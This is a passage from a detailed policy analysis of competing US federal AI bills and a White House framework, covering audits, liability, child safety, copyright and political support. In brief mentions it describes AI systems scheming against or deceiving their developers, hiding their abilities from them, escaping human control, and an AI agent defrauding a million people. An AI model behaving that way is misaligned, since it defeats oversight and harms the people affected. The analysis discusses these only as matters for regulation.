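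Trahan's office argues that shared enforcement keeps the federal government from being a single point of failure. That is true if the Justice Department does nothing, but less so if it sues and then settles for a small sum, because a court-approved settlement might count as a binding decision and end the state's case as well.

Another clause could accidentally weaken enforcement. Section 102 lists CAISI's duties, which include receiving audit results, and then forbids any government to use information that companies provide under that list "to regulate an activity of such entity". This rule makes sense for information that companies volunteer, but a developer could argue that it also covers audit reports, which would make them useless as evidence against the developer. A court would probably reject that argument because the same list directs CAISI to refer audit findings for enforcement.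 The sponsors could still remove the doubt by limiting the clause to voluntary disclosures.

### Whistleblowers and the other titles

The whistleblower section would protect current and former employees and contractors across the economy who report a violation of federal AI law to a regulator, Congress or a supervisor. A worker who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement, double back pay and compensation. The worker would have to show only that the report contributed to the retaliation. The employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. No employment contract could waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration.

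SB 53 protects fewer people but more kinds of disclosure. Its special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Those employees can report that the company poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public even if it has broken no law. Large developers in California must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the whistleblower monthly updates.

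The LessWrong essay praises the federal section for its broad coverage, while Bullock calls it a serious defect because state law already protects people who report violations. His criticism is stronger for catastrophic risks, because the draft doesn't require adequate safeguards, so a company with a dangerous model may not have broken any federal rule. According to Bullock, Trahan's office has signaled that it may be willing to fix both this problem and the weak enforcement of the audits.

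The other three titles would require much less of AI developers. Title II would fund AI education and research on jobs, and would require employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. Title III, on cybersecurity, would require large frontier developers to give the maintainers of critical open-source software access to their models so the maintainers could look for security flaws. Title IV would create test facilities for AI systems and a national pool of computing power and data for researchers, and would promote American technical standards abroad, according to Trahan's section-by-section summary.

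### What the draft adds to state law, and what it drops

The table compares the federal duties with the three state frontier laws that the draft would largely override.

| Rule | June draft | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum revenue for basic duties | $50 million | None | None | None |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
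| Independent audits | Every six months, by licensed auditors | None | None | Every year, without licensing |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Whistleblower protection | Reports of federal violations | Reports of violations or serious danger | None in the act | Yes, with an anonymous channel |
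| Ownership filings | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The audits are the draft's biggest improvement, because two of the three states require none and Illinois, which does, has no licensing system. The draft's slower reporting deadline is a weakness compared with New York and Illinois. If someone stole a model's weights, CAISI might not learn of it for two weeks, unless the theft put lives in immediate danger and the developer had to call the police.

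The $50 million minimum would weaken enforcement against small developers less than it first seems. SB 53 puts basic duties on frontier developers of any size, but its civil penalties apply only to those with more than $500 million in revenue. California therefore already has few ways to punish a small developer that fails to publish a release report.

The draft also defines catastrophic risk more broadly than the state laws, which require the deaths, injuries or property damage to come from a single incident. If an AI agent acting without human oversight stole $1,100 from each of a million people in separate frauds, the $1.1 billion total could qualify under the draft. Under the state laws, the developer could argue that no single fraud came close to $1 billion.

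California's and New York's laws already allow state officials to accept a federal incident report in place of the state one if the federal standards are substantially equivalent or stricter, though New York would still require a copy. The draft's 15-day deadline might meet California's standard but probably not New York's. Congress could use this arrangement to spare developers duplicate reports without overriding either law.

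### Objections to the safety rules, and the replies

Much of the draft's value would depend on the Commerce Department, which would write the transparency rules and house CAISI. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. A skeptical department could license weak auditors and write undemanding rules, while the states would have lost much of their power to do better. Bullock replies that AI might have very serious consequences for national security within ten years, possibly within two. Strong regulation may then be necessary, and the government could not build the expertise for it in days or even months. On that view, even if a reluctant administration carried out the law badly, the next one would have something to build on. However, the main provisions would expire after three years, which weakens this argument.

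American Action Forum asks whether transparency and audits are enough, because AI risks can be hard to anticipate. A developer can document every risk it has thought of and still miss the one that causes a disaster. Hadfield accepts that the necessary tests do not yet exist, and sees this as the reason to license private auditors. A few small organizations, such as METR and Apollo Research, do the strongest independent work, and they depend on whatever access AI companies grant them. Guaranteed access and paying customers should improve the science. But this is a better reason to support auditing as research than to rely on it as a safeguard in 2028, when auditors would have to judge models with methods that their own advocates consider unfinished.

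There is also a political reason not to give the government control over releases. The LessWrong essay predicts that the draft will meet less resistance from business because it would give the government information but no veto. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House is skeptical of bills that would put strict demands on AI companies. A power to block releases might therefore keep the bill from passing. A fine for ignoring an auditor's urgent warning would be a much smaller step, and a sponsor who accepted the audits would seem to have little reason to refuse it.

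The safety rules may also be vulnerable in court. Companies could argue that compulsory safety plans and release reports violate the First Amendment by forcing them to speak, an argument the technology industry has already used against state internet laws. The draft doesn't specify what happens if a court strikes down one part, and courts usually leave the rest of a statute in force. The companies could then be free of the federal duties while the states remained unable to impose their own. The LessWrong essay recommends a clause that would void the transparency rules, the audits and the override together if a court struck down any one of them.

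## What would the Blackburn draft and the White House Framework require of AI developers?

The Blackburn draft would place more duties on AI developers than either of the other proposals and would let people sue them in federal court over harm from AI products. The White House Framework asks Congress to impose few new duties, nearly all of them to protect children. Blackburn presents her draft as a way to carry out the president's agenda, but it contradicts the Framework on copyright and differs sharply from it on liability.

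### The duty of care for chatbots

Section 101 of the bill text from Senator Blackburn's office, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*, would give every developer of an AI chatbot a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to users when designing, developing and operating the chatbot. The duty covers any harm that the developer could reasonably have foreseen and that its work on the chatbot helped to cause. The section doesn't list the harms, so losing money on bad advice might count as well as physical injury.

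The section sets no minimum revenue or number of users, so a two-person start-up would have the same duty as OpenAI. The definition of "chatbot" is also broad. It covers any software that accepts open-ended input and produces new content in response, which seems to include image generators and coding agents. An airline assistant that can discuss only bookings would not count.

The duty protects only the chatbot's users. If a man used a chatbot to plan how to stalk his former wife, the developer would owe her no duty under section 101, though she might have a claim under the draft's product liability title.

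Under the bill text, a company whose software ranks job applicants or reads X-rays would have no duty under section 101, because its product isn't a chatbot. The duty sounds broader in the summary from Senator Blackburn's office, which describes a duty on "AI developers" in their work on "AI platforms". Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026) also reported a duty on AI developers generally.

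The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would write and enforce rules on minimum safeguards. When a company knowingly breaks rules of this kind, the commission can ask a court for civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. State attorneys general could seek court orders and damages for their residents, but users could not sue under this section.

The clause on state lawsuits appears to contain a copying error. It lets a state sue "a covered platform", a term this title doesn't define. The children's title uses the term for social networks, games and similar services, so a chatbot company could argue that states can't sue it. Replacing the phrase with "a developer" would fix this.

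An earlier, more specific version of the duty required AI platforms to regularly assess how their algorithms, engagement features and use of data contributed to psychological, physical and financial harm (Senator Blackburn's office, *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The March text drops these assessments, although the FTC might restore them through its rules on safeguards.

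Blackburn defended the duty in an April article, *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (Senator Blackburn's office, 2026), arguing that companies selling coffee pots or running theme parks owe customers a duty of care and that "Big Tech" is the one exception. She overstates the gap, because ordinary negligence law applies to technology companies too. Her duty would mainly let a regulator require safeguards before anyone had proved an injury in court.

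### Chatbots and children

The GUARD Act has the strictest child-safety rules in any of the three proposals. Everyone who used a chatbot would need an account, and the company would have to verify whether each user was under 18. It would have to check a government ID or use another reliable and commercially reasonable method, and asking for a birth date would not be enough.

On the day the title took effect, companies would have to freeze every existing chatbot account, including prepaid annual subscriptions, until its owner proved their age. A phased deadline would achieve the same result with much less disruption.

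Minors could still use ordinary chatbots but not "AI companions", which are chatbots designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. The definition clearly covers an app that sells virtual girlfriends, but it is harder to apply to a warm general assistant that many teenagers confide in. The company could say it designed the assistant for homework and office work, while a prosecutor could point to features that let it remember a user's troubles and ask about them later.

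Every chatbot would also have to tell users that it isn't human, at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes after that. It could not claim to be a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional. Each violation of the title's rules on age checks, disclosures and companions would carry a civil penalty of up to $100,000. The US Attorney General would enforce these rules, and states could seek court orders but not penalties.

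The title would also create two crimes, punishable by fines of up to $100,000 per offense. The first is offering a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it poses a risk of drawing minors into sexually explicit conduct. The second covers chatbots that encourage suicide, self-injury or imminent violence, and it protects adults as well as minors.

The Kids Online Safety Act would affect fewer AI developers. It probably wouldn't cover a stand-alone chatbot, but an AI company that also runs a social network, such as Meta, would have to comply.

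The Blackburn draft would require social networks and other covered services to take reasonable care with features that keep minors online, such as infinite scrolling, autoplay and notifications, to prevent harms including eating disorders, suicidal behavior, compulsive use and sexual exploitation. Minors' accounts would start with the most protective settings, and parental controls would be on by default for children under 13. Social networks with more than 10 million monthly US users would have to publish a yearly report based on an independent audit.

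State attorneys general could enforce the rules on settings, disclosures and reports, but only the FTC could enforce the duty of care. This limit probably reflects a fear that state officials would use a vague duty to suppress speech they disliked. Blackburn's chatbot duty is just as vague but has no such limit. Most of the children's title would take effect 18 months after enactment.

### Federal testing of advanced models

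Title VI contains the Blackburn draft's main rules on catastrophic risk. It covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in the June draft, but has no revenue test. It would therefore apply to Safe Superintelligence, the well-funded lab without revenue that the June draft would miss, as soon as the lab took steps to begin a training run of that size.

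Developers would have to take part in a testing program at the Energy Department and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data, weights and details of how they trained it. The June draft would give auditors access to records and systems but would not let the government demand the weights. A collection of every leading lab's weights would be an obvious target for foreign spies, and Title VI has no rules on how the department must protect the weights.

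The program would estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", in which a system deceives the people who design or operate it. It also covers a significant erosion of "civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Laboratory tests can't measure what a model will do to the labor market, though they can check whether it hides its abilities from its developers.

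Nobody could deploy an advanced system without meeting these obligations. Violations would be fined at least $1 million per day, with no upper limit, whereas the June draft caps fines at $1 million per day.

A developer would have to cooperate with the tests and give the department everything it asked for, but could then release its system immediately, even if the system had failed every test. The department would send the developer a report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them.

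It is also unclear whether a developer "participates" in the program while its system is still being tested. If so, the developer could release the system before the results arrive. If not, the department could delay a release indefinitely by testing slowly. A fixed testing period would solve both problems.

Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Department would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress, covering licensing and the monitoring of AI hardware. The program would also prepare options for preventing or managing "artificial superintelligence", including "potential nationalization". The draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work on its own for long periods, match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control. Congress would not have to act on these proposals. The program would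 end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Under Title VI, the government would learn more about advanced models than under the June draft, but the public would learn less. Developers would not have to publish safety plans or release reports, nor would they have to report safety incidents, and the government's testing would be classified. After the July attack on Hugging Face, the department could have demanded information from OpenAI, but this title would not have required OpenAI to volunteer it.

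### Lawsuits over defective AI products

Title VII, the AI LEAD Act, would let people sue the developer of any AI system, however small. Barnes & Thornburg describes the bill as a move toward product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective goods. A victim could sue in federal court on any of four grounds:

- The developer designed the system carelessly.
- It failed to give adequate instructions or warnings.
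- The system did not live up to an express promise.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way.

The last ground is strict liability, which means the developer must pay even if it took every possible precaution. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could also sue, and victims could bring class actions. Plaintiffs would normally have four years to sue after discovering the harm and its cause.

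The title defines harm to include financial loss, damage to reputation and serious emotional distress. If an AI bookkeeping program deleted a shop's unpaid invoices and cost it $80,000, the shop could sue the developer under the act. Traditional product liability law usually excludes purely financial losses and leaves them to the contract between buyer and seller.

A plaintiff who alleged careless design would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. An outsider would find this hard, since it could mean showing that different training data would have produced a safer model. The draft doesn't expressly apply the same requirement to strict liability claims, so plaintiffs' lawyers would probably prefer to bring those. A court might extend the requirement to them, because otherwise it would have little effect.

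The title is better suited to products a company sells than to systems it runs internally. Its definition of a developer includes a company that builds AI for its own use, but its design tests depend on whether the product was safe "at the time of sale or distribution". If Hugging Face sued over the July attack, OpenAI could reply that it had never sold or distributed its experimental models. Hugging Face would answer that the title counts training and testing as part of design, and that OpenAI had done both carelessly.

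A business that uses another company's AI would generally be liable only if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it, but it might have to pay instead of the developer if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. For example, a hospital could owe the full damages for a diagnostic tool it had bought in good faith from a start-up that later went bankrupt. This would protect injured patients but also push hospitals toward large suppliers. Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits.

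### Copyright and digital replicas

The draft would settle the largest copyright dispute in AI in favor of authors and artists. Copyright law normally requires permission to copy a work, but the fair use doctrine allows some exceptions. AI companies rely on it to defend training on books, articles and images. In June 2025, for example, a federal judge held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training language models on books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not.

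Under section 1501, unauthorized copying or processing of copyrighted works to train or develop AI "shall not constitute fair use". Existing law normally lets the owner of a registered work claim at least $750 for each work infringed, so a developer that trained on a million registered books without permission could owe $750 million.

The rule has no exception for research or small models. A linguist who trained a model on newspaper articles to study changes in grammar would lose the fair use defense, as would the largest AI companies. An email provider that trained a spam filter on its customers' messages might need permission from the people who wrote them, because copyright protects most emails. The sponsor could narrow the rule to commercial models that generate content.

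Section 1501 also covers distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an older one. The law would presume that the new model contained the copyrighted material used to train the older one, unless the new model's developer proved otherwise by clear and convincing evidence. A start-up that distilled another company's model could rarely prove this, since it wouldn't know what material the other company had used.

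Two other titles would help copyright owners detect and prevent such uses. Under the TRAIN Act, a writer who believed in good faith that a company had trained a generative model on her novel could have a court clerk issue a subpoena for the records. If the company didn't comply, a court would presume that it had copied the book. Title XIV would let creators attach information about a work's origin to the file and make it illegal to knowingly use such a file for commercial AI training without the owner's consent.

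The NO FAKES Act, which Axios reports Blackburn co-sponsored with Delaware Democrat Chris Coons, would give people the right to control digital replicas of themselves for life. The right would last for ten years after death, and heirs who kept using it could extend that period to as long as 70 years. The act makes exceptions for news, documentaries, commentary and parody, but labeling a replica as AI-generated would not be a defense.

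Most liability would fall on people who distribute a replica, and on websites that leave it up after the person imitated complains. A developer would be liable only if its product was mainly designed to imitate particular people without permission, had little other commercial purpose, or was marketed for that use. An app marketed as a way to "sing like" a named star would qualify, but a general voice generator would not, even if some customers used it to imitate the same singer.

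An individual who knowingly posted an unauthorized replica would owe at least $5,000 per work. A website that had made no good-faith effort to comply would owe $5,000 for each copy or display, up to $750,000 per work. Victims could instead claim their actual losses plus the defendant's profits if that came to more.

### Section 230 and political bias

The repeal of Section 230 would take effect two years after enactment. Senator Blackburn's office had proposed only to reform it in December 2025.

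Repealing Section 230 would matter most to AI companies that host other people's content. A platform for sharing AI models could face lawsuits over a model that a user uploaded, and a social network could face them over users' deepfakes. The repeal would matter less to companies that only offer chatbots, because it is already doubtful that Section 230 protects a chatbot's answers. The law covers information that someone else provides, and a chatbot's developer arguably helps create its answers.

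The two-year delay would give Congress time to write a replacement, but the draft doesn't contain one. Without a replacement, websites would have to rely on the First Amendment and ordinary legal defenses, and many would probably remove more lawful posts to avoid lawsuits.

Title VIII would require an annual independent audit of every "high-risk" AI system for discrimination based on viewpoint or political affiliation. The provider would send the results to the FTC. A system is high-risk if its use poses a significant risk to health, safety, rights or economic security, and the FTC would decide which systems qualify. A hospital system that predicts which patients need intensive care might need a yearly audit for political bias but not for racial bias. A general chatbot that answers questions about elections might not need an audit.

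Title XVI would make political neutrality a condition of selling large language models to federal agencies. A developer could show compliance by disclosing the results of its evaluations or its system prompt (the standing instructions it gives a model). If an agency canceled a contract because the model was biased, the developer would have to pay for the model's removal.

The draft would also impose duties on other companies, not only on AI developers. Publicly traded companies would have to report to the Labor Department every quarter on jobs that AI had eliminated or created, and would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Owners of data centers that use at least 20 megawatts of power would have to agree to pay for the new electricity supply they need, or risk losing federal subsidies.

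### The White House's seven areas

The White House Framework covers child safety, communities, creators, free speech, innovation, the workforce and preemption. Its recommendations are nonbinding (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*). They set no thresholds or penalties, and most concern what government should do. Only the child safety recommendations clearly call for Congress to regulate AI products.

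The White House Framework asks Congress to require AI services that minors are likely to use to include features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. These services would also have to determine users' ages using "commercially reasonable" methods that protect privacy, "such as parental attestation". Parents would get tools to manage privacy, screen time and the content their children see. Congress would confirm that existing limits on collecting children's data apply to AI training.

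The Framework's recommendations for minors are milder than the GUARD Act. A law based on the Framework might let a company rely on a parent to confirm that a child is 15. Blackburn's draft would require an age check about as reliable as checking an ID, and would then bar the child from using AI companions. The Framework doesn't recommend banning any AI product for minors.

For communities, the White House wants protection from higher electricity bills, faster federal permits for AI infrastructure, and stronger enforcement against AI-enabled scams. For creators, it suggests a federal right over digital replicas, with exceptions for parody and news. Congress could also let copyright owners negotiate collectively for payment from AI companies without breaking antitrust law.

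The free-speech recommendations would restrict the government, not developers. Congress would bar federal agencies from pressuring AI companies to change content for partisan reasons and give people a remedy when agencies tried to censor an AI platform. The White House also proposes wider access to federal data for training models and "regulatory sandboxes", which usually let companies test products under relaxed rules. For the workforce, it recommends adding AI training to existing education programs by "non-regulatory methods".

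The White House Framework would rely on existing agencies that know their industries, and on standards written by industry, rather than create a new rulemaking body. The Food and Drug Administration would presumably oversee medical AI, and banking regulators would oversee AI lending tools. Latham & Watkins calls this a "light-touch" approach. This approach works reasonably well for AI with a single use, but no existing industry regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model that can write code, give medical advice and plan a cyberattack.

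The Framework does not mention catastrophic risk. Its closest recommendation is that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand frontier models and plan for "potential concerns", partly by consulting the developers. Developers would not have to test their models, publish safety plans, report incidents or answer the agencies' questions.

### The June executive order

The administration moved somewhat closer to federal testing on 2 June 2026, two days before the June draft appeared. Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that invites developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reports that access would begin up to 30 days before a wider release. The order gave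 several agencies, including the Treasury Department and the National Security Agency, 60 days to act.

The order's main concern is cybersecurity. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it sets up a partnership in which the government, AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure find and fix software flaws, and some "trusted partners" can also get early access to models. If a new model can find weaknesses in power grid software, a month's notice gives operators time to fix them before criminals can use the model. Austin and Barsky (2026), in *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight*, add that the order creates a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and tells prosecutors to prioritize AI-enabled attacks.

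Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rejects mandatory licensing or approval before release. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that Trump had postponed an earlier signing because he worried a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the final version cut the review period from a proposed 90 days to 30.

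A weakness of voluntary review is that the developer with the most to hide has the least reason to take part. A review shortly before release would also miss dangers that arise earlier, as in the July attack on Hugging Face.

Even so, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues think the order could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026). Agencies that test models under a voluntary program will gain staff and methods they could use under a mandatory one. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration also showed that it will compel a developer in a particular case, when it used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5.

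### Where the two documents conflict

Commentators disagree about how far Blackburn's draft departs from the president's policy. Alston & Bird finds that it generally reflects the Framework's priorities but differs notably on copyright, developers' liability and Section 230. IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights* concludes that the draft runs counter to the December executive order. The draft and the Framework both address children, creators, electricity bills and free speech, but they differ, mostly over how much AI companies should have to do or pay.

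The two proposals conflict most clearly on copyright. The White House believes that training on copyrighted material is legal, and asks Congress not to affect how the courts decide the question. Blackburn's draft would decide it by statute, against the AI companies, so no compromise wording could satisfy both positions.

The conflict over liability is less direct. The White House warns Congress against "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation, but it does so in the section on child safety. Its recommendation against penalizing developers for other people's misuse applies only to the states, so a federal right to sue would not strictly violate it. But Title VII would let state attorneys general sue a developer over a criminal's foreseeable misuse of its product, which is very close to what the White House wants to prevent.

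The Framework doesn't mention Section 230, so repeal would not explicitly contradict it. But repeal would be hard to reconcile with the warning about litigation, since it would mainly allow lawsuits that courts now dismiss.

Another conflict, over federal testing, became clear only in June. The Blackburn draft would bar developers from releasing an advanced model until they had met the Energy Department's requirements. The executive order makes early review voluntary and disclaims any intent to make it a condition of release.

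The bias audits may also conflict with the Framework. A company that had to report its models' political leanings to a federal agency every year might adjust the models' answers to please whichever party controlled the agency. The White House asks Congress to prevent such pressure. However, Title XVI would write into law an existing Trump order on federal purchases of AI, so Blackburn can fairly claim to be carrying out his agenda on that subject.

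The two documents differ even though Blackburn had been working with the White House on her draft, according to a source who spoke to Axios. The source also said she expected further negotiation, so the draft may contain demands that she was prepared to trade away.

The table compares what the three proposals would require.

| Subject | June draft | Blackburn draft | White House Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
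| Catastrophic risk | Safety plans from the largest developers; release and incident reports from those with over $50 million in revenue | Energy Department testing of models above 10^26 operations; fines of at least $1 million a day | No duties for developers |
| Outside audits | Safety audits every six months for the largest developers | Yearly audits of high-risk AI for political bias, and of large social networks for child safety | None |
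| Child safety | No specific duties | Age checks for all chatbot users; no AI companions for minors; Kids Online Safety Act | Age checks, parental tools, and features against exploitation and self-harm |
| Copyright | No rule on training | Training without permission is not fair use | Leave fair use to the courts |
| Liability | No new right for victims to sue developers | Federal lawsuits, including strict liability; repeal of Section 230 | Avoid open-ended liability; no state penalties for misuse by others |
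| Regulator | Commerce Department, through CAISI | Mainly the FTC, Energy Department and Justice Department | Existing agencies; no new rulemaking body |

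## Who supports and who opposes each proposal?

None of the three proposals has enough votes to pass. The June draft has sponsors from both parties, but neither party's leaders have backed it. Unions, consumer groups and many state legislators oppose it. The Blackburn draft has many outside supporters but no Democratic cosponsor. House Republican leaders welcomed the White House Framework, while House Democrats responded with a bill to protect state authority.

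Members of Congress who put their names to a proposal show that someone in their party will defend it. Party leaders and committee chairs largely decide whether it gets a vote. Outside groups can do neither, but they can make a yes vote politically risky for members who need their endorsements.

### The six members behind the June draft

The title page of the House text lists only Obernolte and Trahan as sponsors. Obernolte's office says the other four members "joined in releasing the proposal for public feedback", which is a weaker commitment than sponsoring it.

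Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, made the usual conservative case for preemption, that a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" would put the United States behind China. She also said the draft would still let states and parents protect children. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, wanted "clear rules of the road" and said he had been working to get CAISI more money in the 2027 budget. He was the only one of the four who said he looked forward to introducing the bill.

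The two Democrats were more guarded. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia said the country needed a plan to protect national security and workers, and that Congress had to "get a bipartisan conversation started". Scott Peters of California called the draft "an encouraging first step" and asked to hear from the people it would affect. Neither mentioned state laws, so either could vote against the override without contradicting his statement.

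Trahan defends the override. Axios quotes an op-ed in which she and Obernolte object to protections that "exist only in a handful of states". This gives Democrats their own reason to want a national law, since an engineer in Tennessee would get the same whistleblower protection as one in California. The argument is weaker for safety plans, because anyone can read a plan that a lab publishes to comply with California law.

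### Party leaders, committee chairs and the White House

Three House Democrats, Ted Lieu of California, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, rejected the draft on the day it came out. They co-chair the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, which the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, created in December 2025 to develop expertise on AI policy. In the commission's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), they said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and that they did not support it "as it currently stands", wording that leaves room for amendments. But they also said that many of the organizations they consulted agreed the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

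Their statement contains no specific objection. Lieu gave one the following week, saying the draft would not work because "there's a lot of issues it does not cover", according to The Center Square's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*. He promised a framework from the commission by the end of the year. A bill that covered more issues might also override more state law, so his complaint differs from the one most outside groups make.

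Two other members of the commission, Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone, may matter more to the bill's chances. *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025), from Lofgren's office, lists them as ex officio co-chairs because they are the senior Democrats on the House science committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee, respectively. The June statement came only from the other three co-chairs. When a party wins the House, as Democrats did in November 2026, its senior member on a committee usually becomes the chair, so Lofgren and Pallone could soon decide which AI bills get hearings.

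Republican leaders said little about the June draft. Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that he had not reviewed it and that the House would act on AI once members could agree on a package. Obernolte told Politico that he would go ahead anyway. Because the draft covers subjects that belong to several House committees, he planned to divide it into separate bills, each of which would need a cooperative committee chair.

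The White House's position is less clear. Axios described it as skeptical of strict requirements on companies. Bullock saw a "remarkable shift" after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, when administration officials who had dismissed the national security risks of AI began to take them seriously. In September, however, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". A day earlier, Johnson had warned that Congress should "not smother American innovation" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Both were talking about AI regulation in general, but a bill with mandatory audits would have to get past them.

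### Unions, safety groups, companies and state legislators

The teachers' and flight attendants' unions said "Hard no" to the June draft. In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, their presidents, Randi Weingarten and Sara Nelson, call the bill a "giveaway to the AI industry" that blocks "responsible state laws". They say they are echoing the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation. In a letter on federal AI legislation published by the Economic Policy Institute, the AFL-CIO and other groups say they want federal law to be "a floor, not a ceiling", because they expect any fixed set of protections to become obsolete quickly.

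Weingarten and Nelson also cite "recent polls" in which overwhelming majorities call AI regulation urgent. They don't identify the polls or describe the questions and samples. Even a well-designed poll showing that people consider regulation urgent would not count against the draft, because the draft would regulate AI too. A useful poll question would be whether people would give up some state rules in return for federal ones.

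On 18 June, more than 130 groups asked congressional leaders to reject the draft. Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) lists Common Cause and the service workers' union SEIU among the signers. Their letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), calls some provisions worthwhile, including transparency for the largest developers and money for workforce training. But the signers say Congress could pass those "on their own merits, whenever it likes", and should not have to "buy them" with a ban on state regulation.

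That is doubtful as a prediction. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen, another opponent, argues that states must keep their powers because Congress has failed to pass meaningful protections for children online or for consumer data. But that record also suggests that Congress would not easily pass the draft's safety rules without a concession to members who want preemption. Branch also objects in the Washington Examiner that the safety rules would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them.

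The draft would create the licensed audits that many safety groups want, but some of these groups object to overriding state laws. Roll Call reports that Brad Carson, the president of ARI and a former Democratic congressman, called preempting state laws a "generational mistake". A few days before the draft appeared, ARI began an advertising campaign in Massachusetts urging Trahan, a sponsor of the draft, to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

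Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, was more positive. He praised the draft's bipartisanship and attention to catastrophic risk, and he supports the audits. But he opposes the override, arguing that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". By that test the draft does fairly well on outside audits, which only Illinois requires, but badly on training data, because it would displace California's AB 2013 without imposing any duty in its place. Bullock also calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thinks that, as written, its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

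Branch says "Big Tech is celebrating" the draft, but the trade group NetChoice has reservations. Its policy director, Patrick Hedger, supports the effort in general, including the education and workforce provisions, but objects to an "aggressive auditing regime" and to data sharing that might expose trade secrets. The Washington Examiner lists industry groups among the draft's opponents, which overstates NetChoice's opposition. The sponsors face conflicting demands because NetChoice wants to weaken the audits, the part safety groups like best, while those groups want to remove or narrow the override that many companies have sought for more than a year.

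In a letter to both chambers of Congress on 16 June, 203 state legislators objected to the draft. They wrote that it would "freeze a sweeping set of state laws" while the technology was changing rapidly, according to the text published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, from Senator Mike Moore's office, describes the signers as bipartisan. They make up fewer than 3% of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators, so the letter is evidence of organized opposition but not of what most state legislators think.

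Moore, a Massachusetts state senator, supports the legislators' case by noting that his state passed a law similar to the federal Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images shared without consent, almost a year before Congress acted. This is good evidence that states can move faster, but weaker evidence against the June draft, which would leave states free to regulate the distribution of such images. The legislators' other argument is more relevant to the draft. They say Congress regulated social media companies lightly, let them write their own rules, and left families to deal with the consequences. The same could happen under the draft if its audits turned out to be weak.

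### Too broad for many Democrats, too narrow for many Republicans

Most of the draft's critics on the left want a narrower override or none at all. The evidence that Republicans wanted a broader one is less direct. Their leaders mostly avoided discussing the text, so the evidence comes from what they had supported before. On 20 March, five senior House Republicans promised to act on the White House Framework, which, unlike the June draft, would stop states from unduly burdening lawful uses of AI and from penalizing developers for misuse by others. The moratorium that House Republicans passed in 2025 also covered rules on the use of AI, and would have lasted ten years.

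A Republican who wants to protect businesses from Colorado's rules on automated decisions would get little from the June draft, but would have to accept mandatory audits and fines of up to $1 million a day. A Democrat who likes California's AB 2013 would think the same draft overrides too much.

Positions don't always follow party lines. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter" in June, and the Washington Examiner reports that activists on both the left and the right have sought strong state rules. Their reasons differ, since some conservatives distrust federal power as much as they distrust technology companies. If the sponsors broadened the override to please Republican leaders, they could lose the support of members like Roy and most Democrats.

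### Senator Blackburn's coalition

Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft has no official cosponsors, Democratic or Republican, because it cannot have any until it is introduced. Blackburn could still have named senators who supported the text, as Obernolte and Trahan named House members. *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), published by her office, lists supporters as of 22 April but includes no other member of Congress.

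Many of the separate bills in the draft do have sponsors from both parties. The table shows the lead senators on seven of them.

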